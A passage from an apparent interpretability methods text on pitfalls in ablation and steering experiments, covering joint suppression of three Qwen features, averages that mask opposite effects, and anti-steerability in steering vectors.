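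When single units have almost no effect, the natural remedy is to remove several together, as with the six vowel neurons in Llama. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this with three Qwen features, labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". Suppressing any one of them at $c = -500$ left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe but filled with meaningless codes.

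This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 with random directions that distorted the activations about as much and none of 360 with five other sets of three features. Those other sets also damaged the text, but in different ways. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen call the three features "jointly necessary", but that is too strong, because more than 90% of the answers did not fail this way. Still, the comparison shows that removing features one at a time can miss their combined effect.

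### Averages that hide reversals

An average effect in the predicted direction does not mean that most inputs behave as predicted. If steering raises a behaviour's log-odds by 2 on 70% of inputs and lowers them by 1.5 on the other 30%, the average is

$$0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 1.5 = 0.95,$$

which looks like a moderate success.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes two real cases. In one, an SAE feature seemed important for the task with Mary and John but was involved only in sentences where the repeated name came first. In the other, steering a model's stated views on gun rights worked smoothly on average, but a significant fraction of examples moved the opposite way.

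*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises similar results that Tan and colleagues published in 2024 for Llama 2 7B and Qwen 14B. When they steered with directions computed from contrasting examples of a behaviour, many inputs showed "anti-steerability", a change opposite to the intended one. This was partly because the models favoured certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even though the training examples were balanced. A unit's label can fail in the same way if the unit pushes towards an answer's letter and the test rewards that letter.

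As with minimal pairs, the researcher should report both the average effect and the share of inputs where the effect went in the predicted direction. If the effect appears only in a subset, such as sentences with one order of names, the researcher should limit the claim to that subset and confirm it on new inputs.
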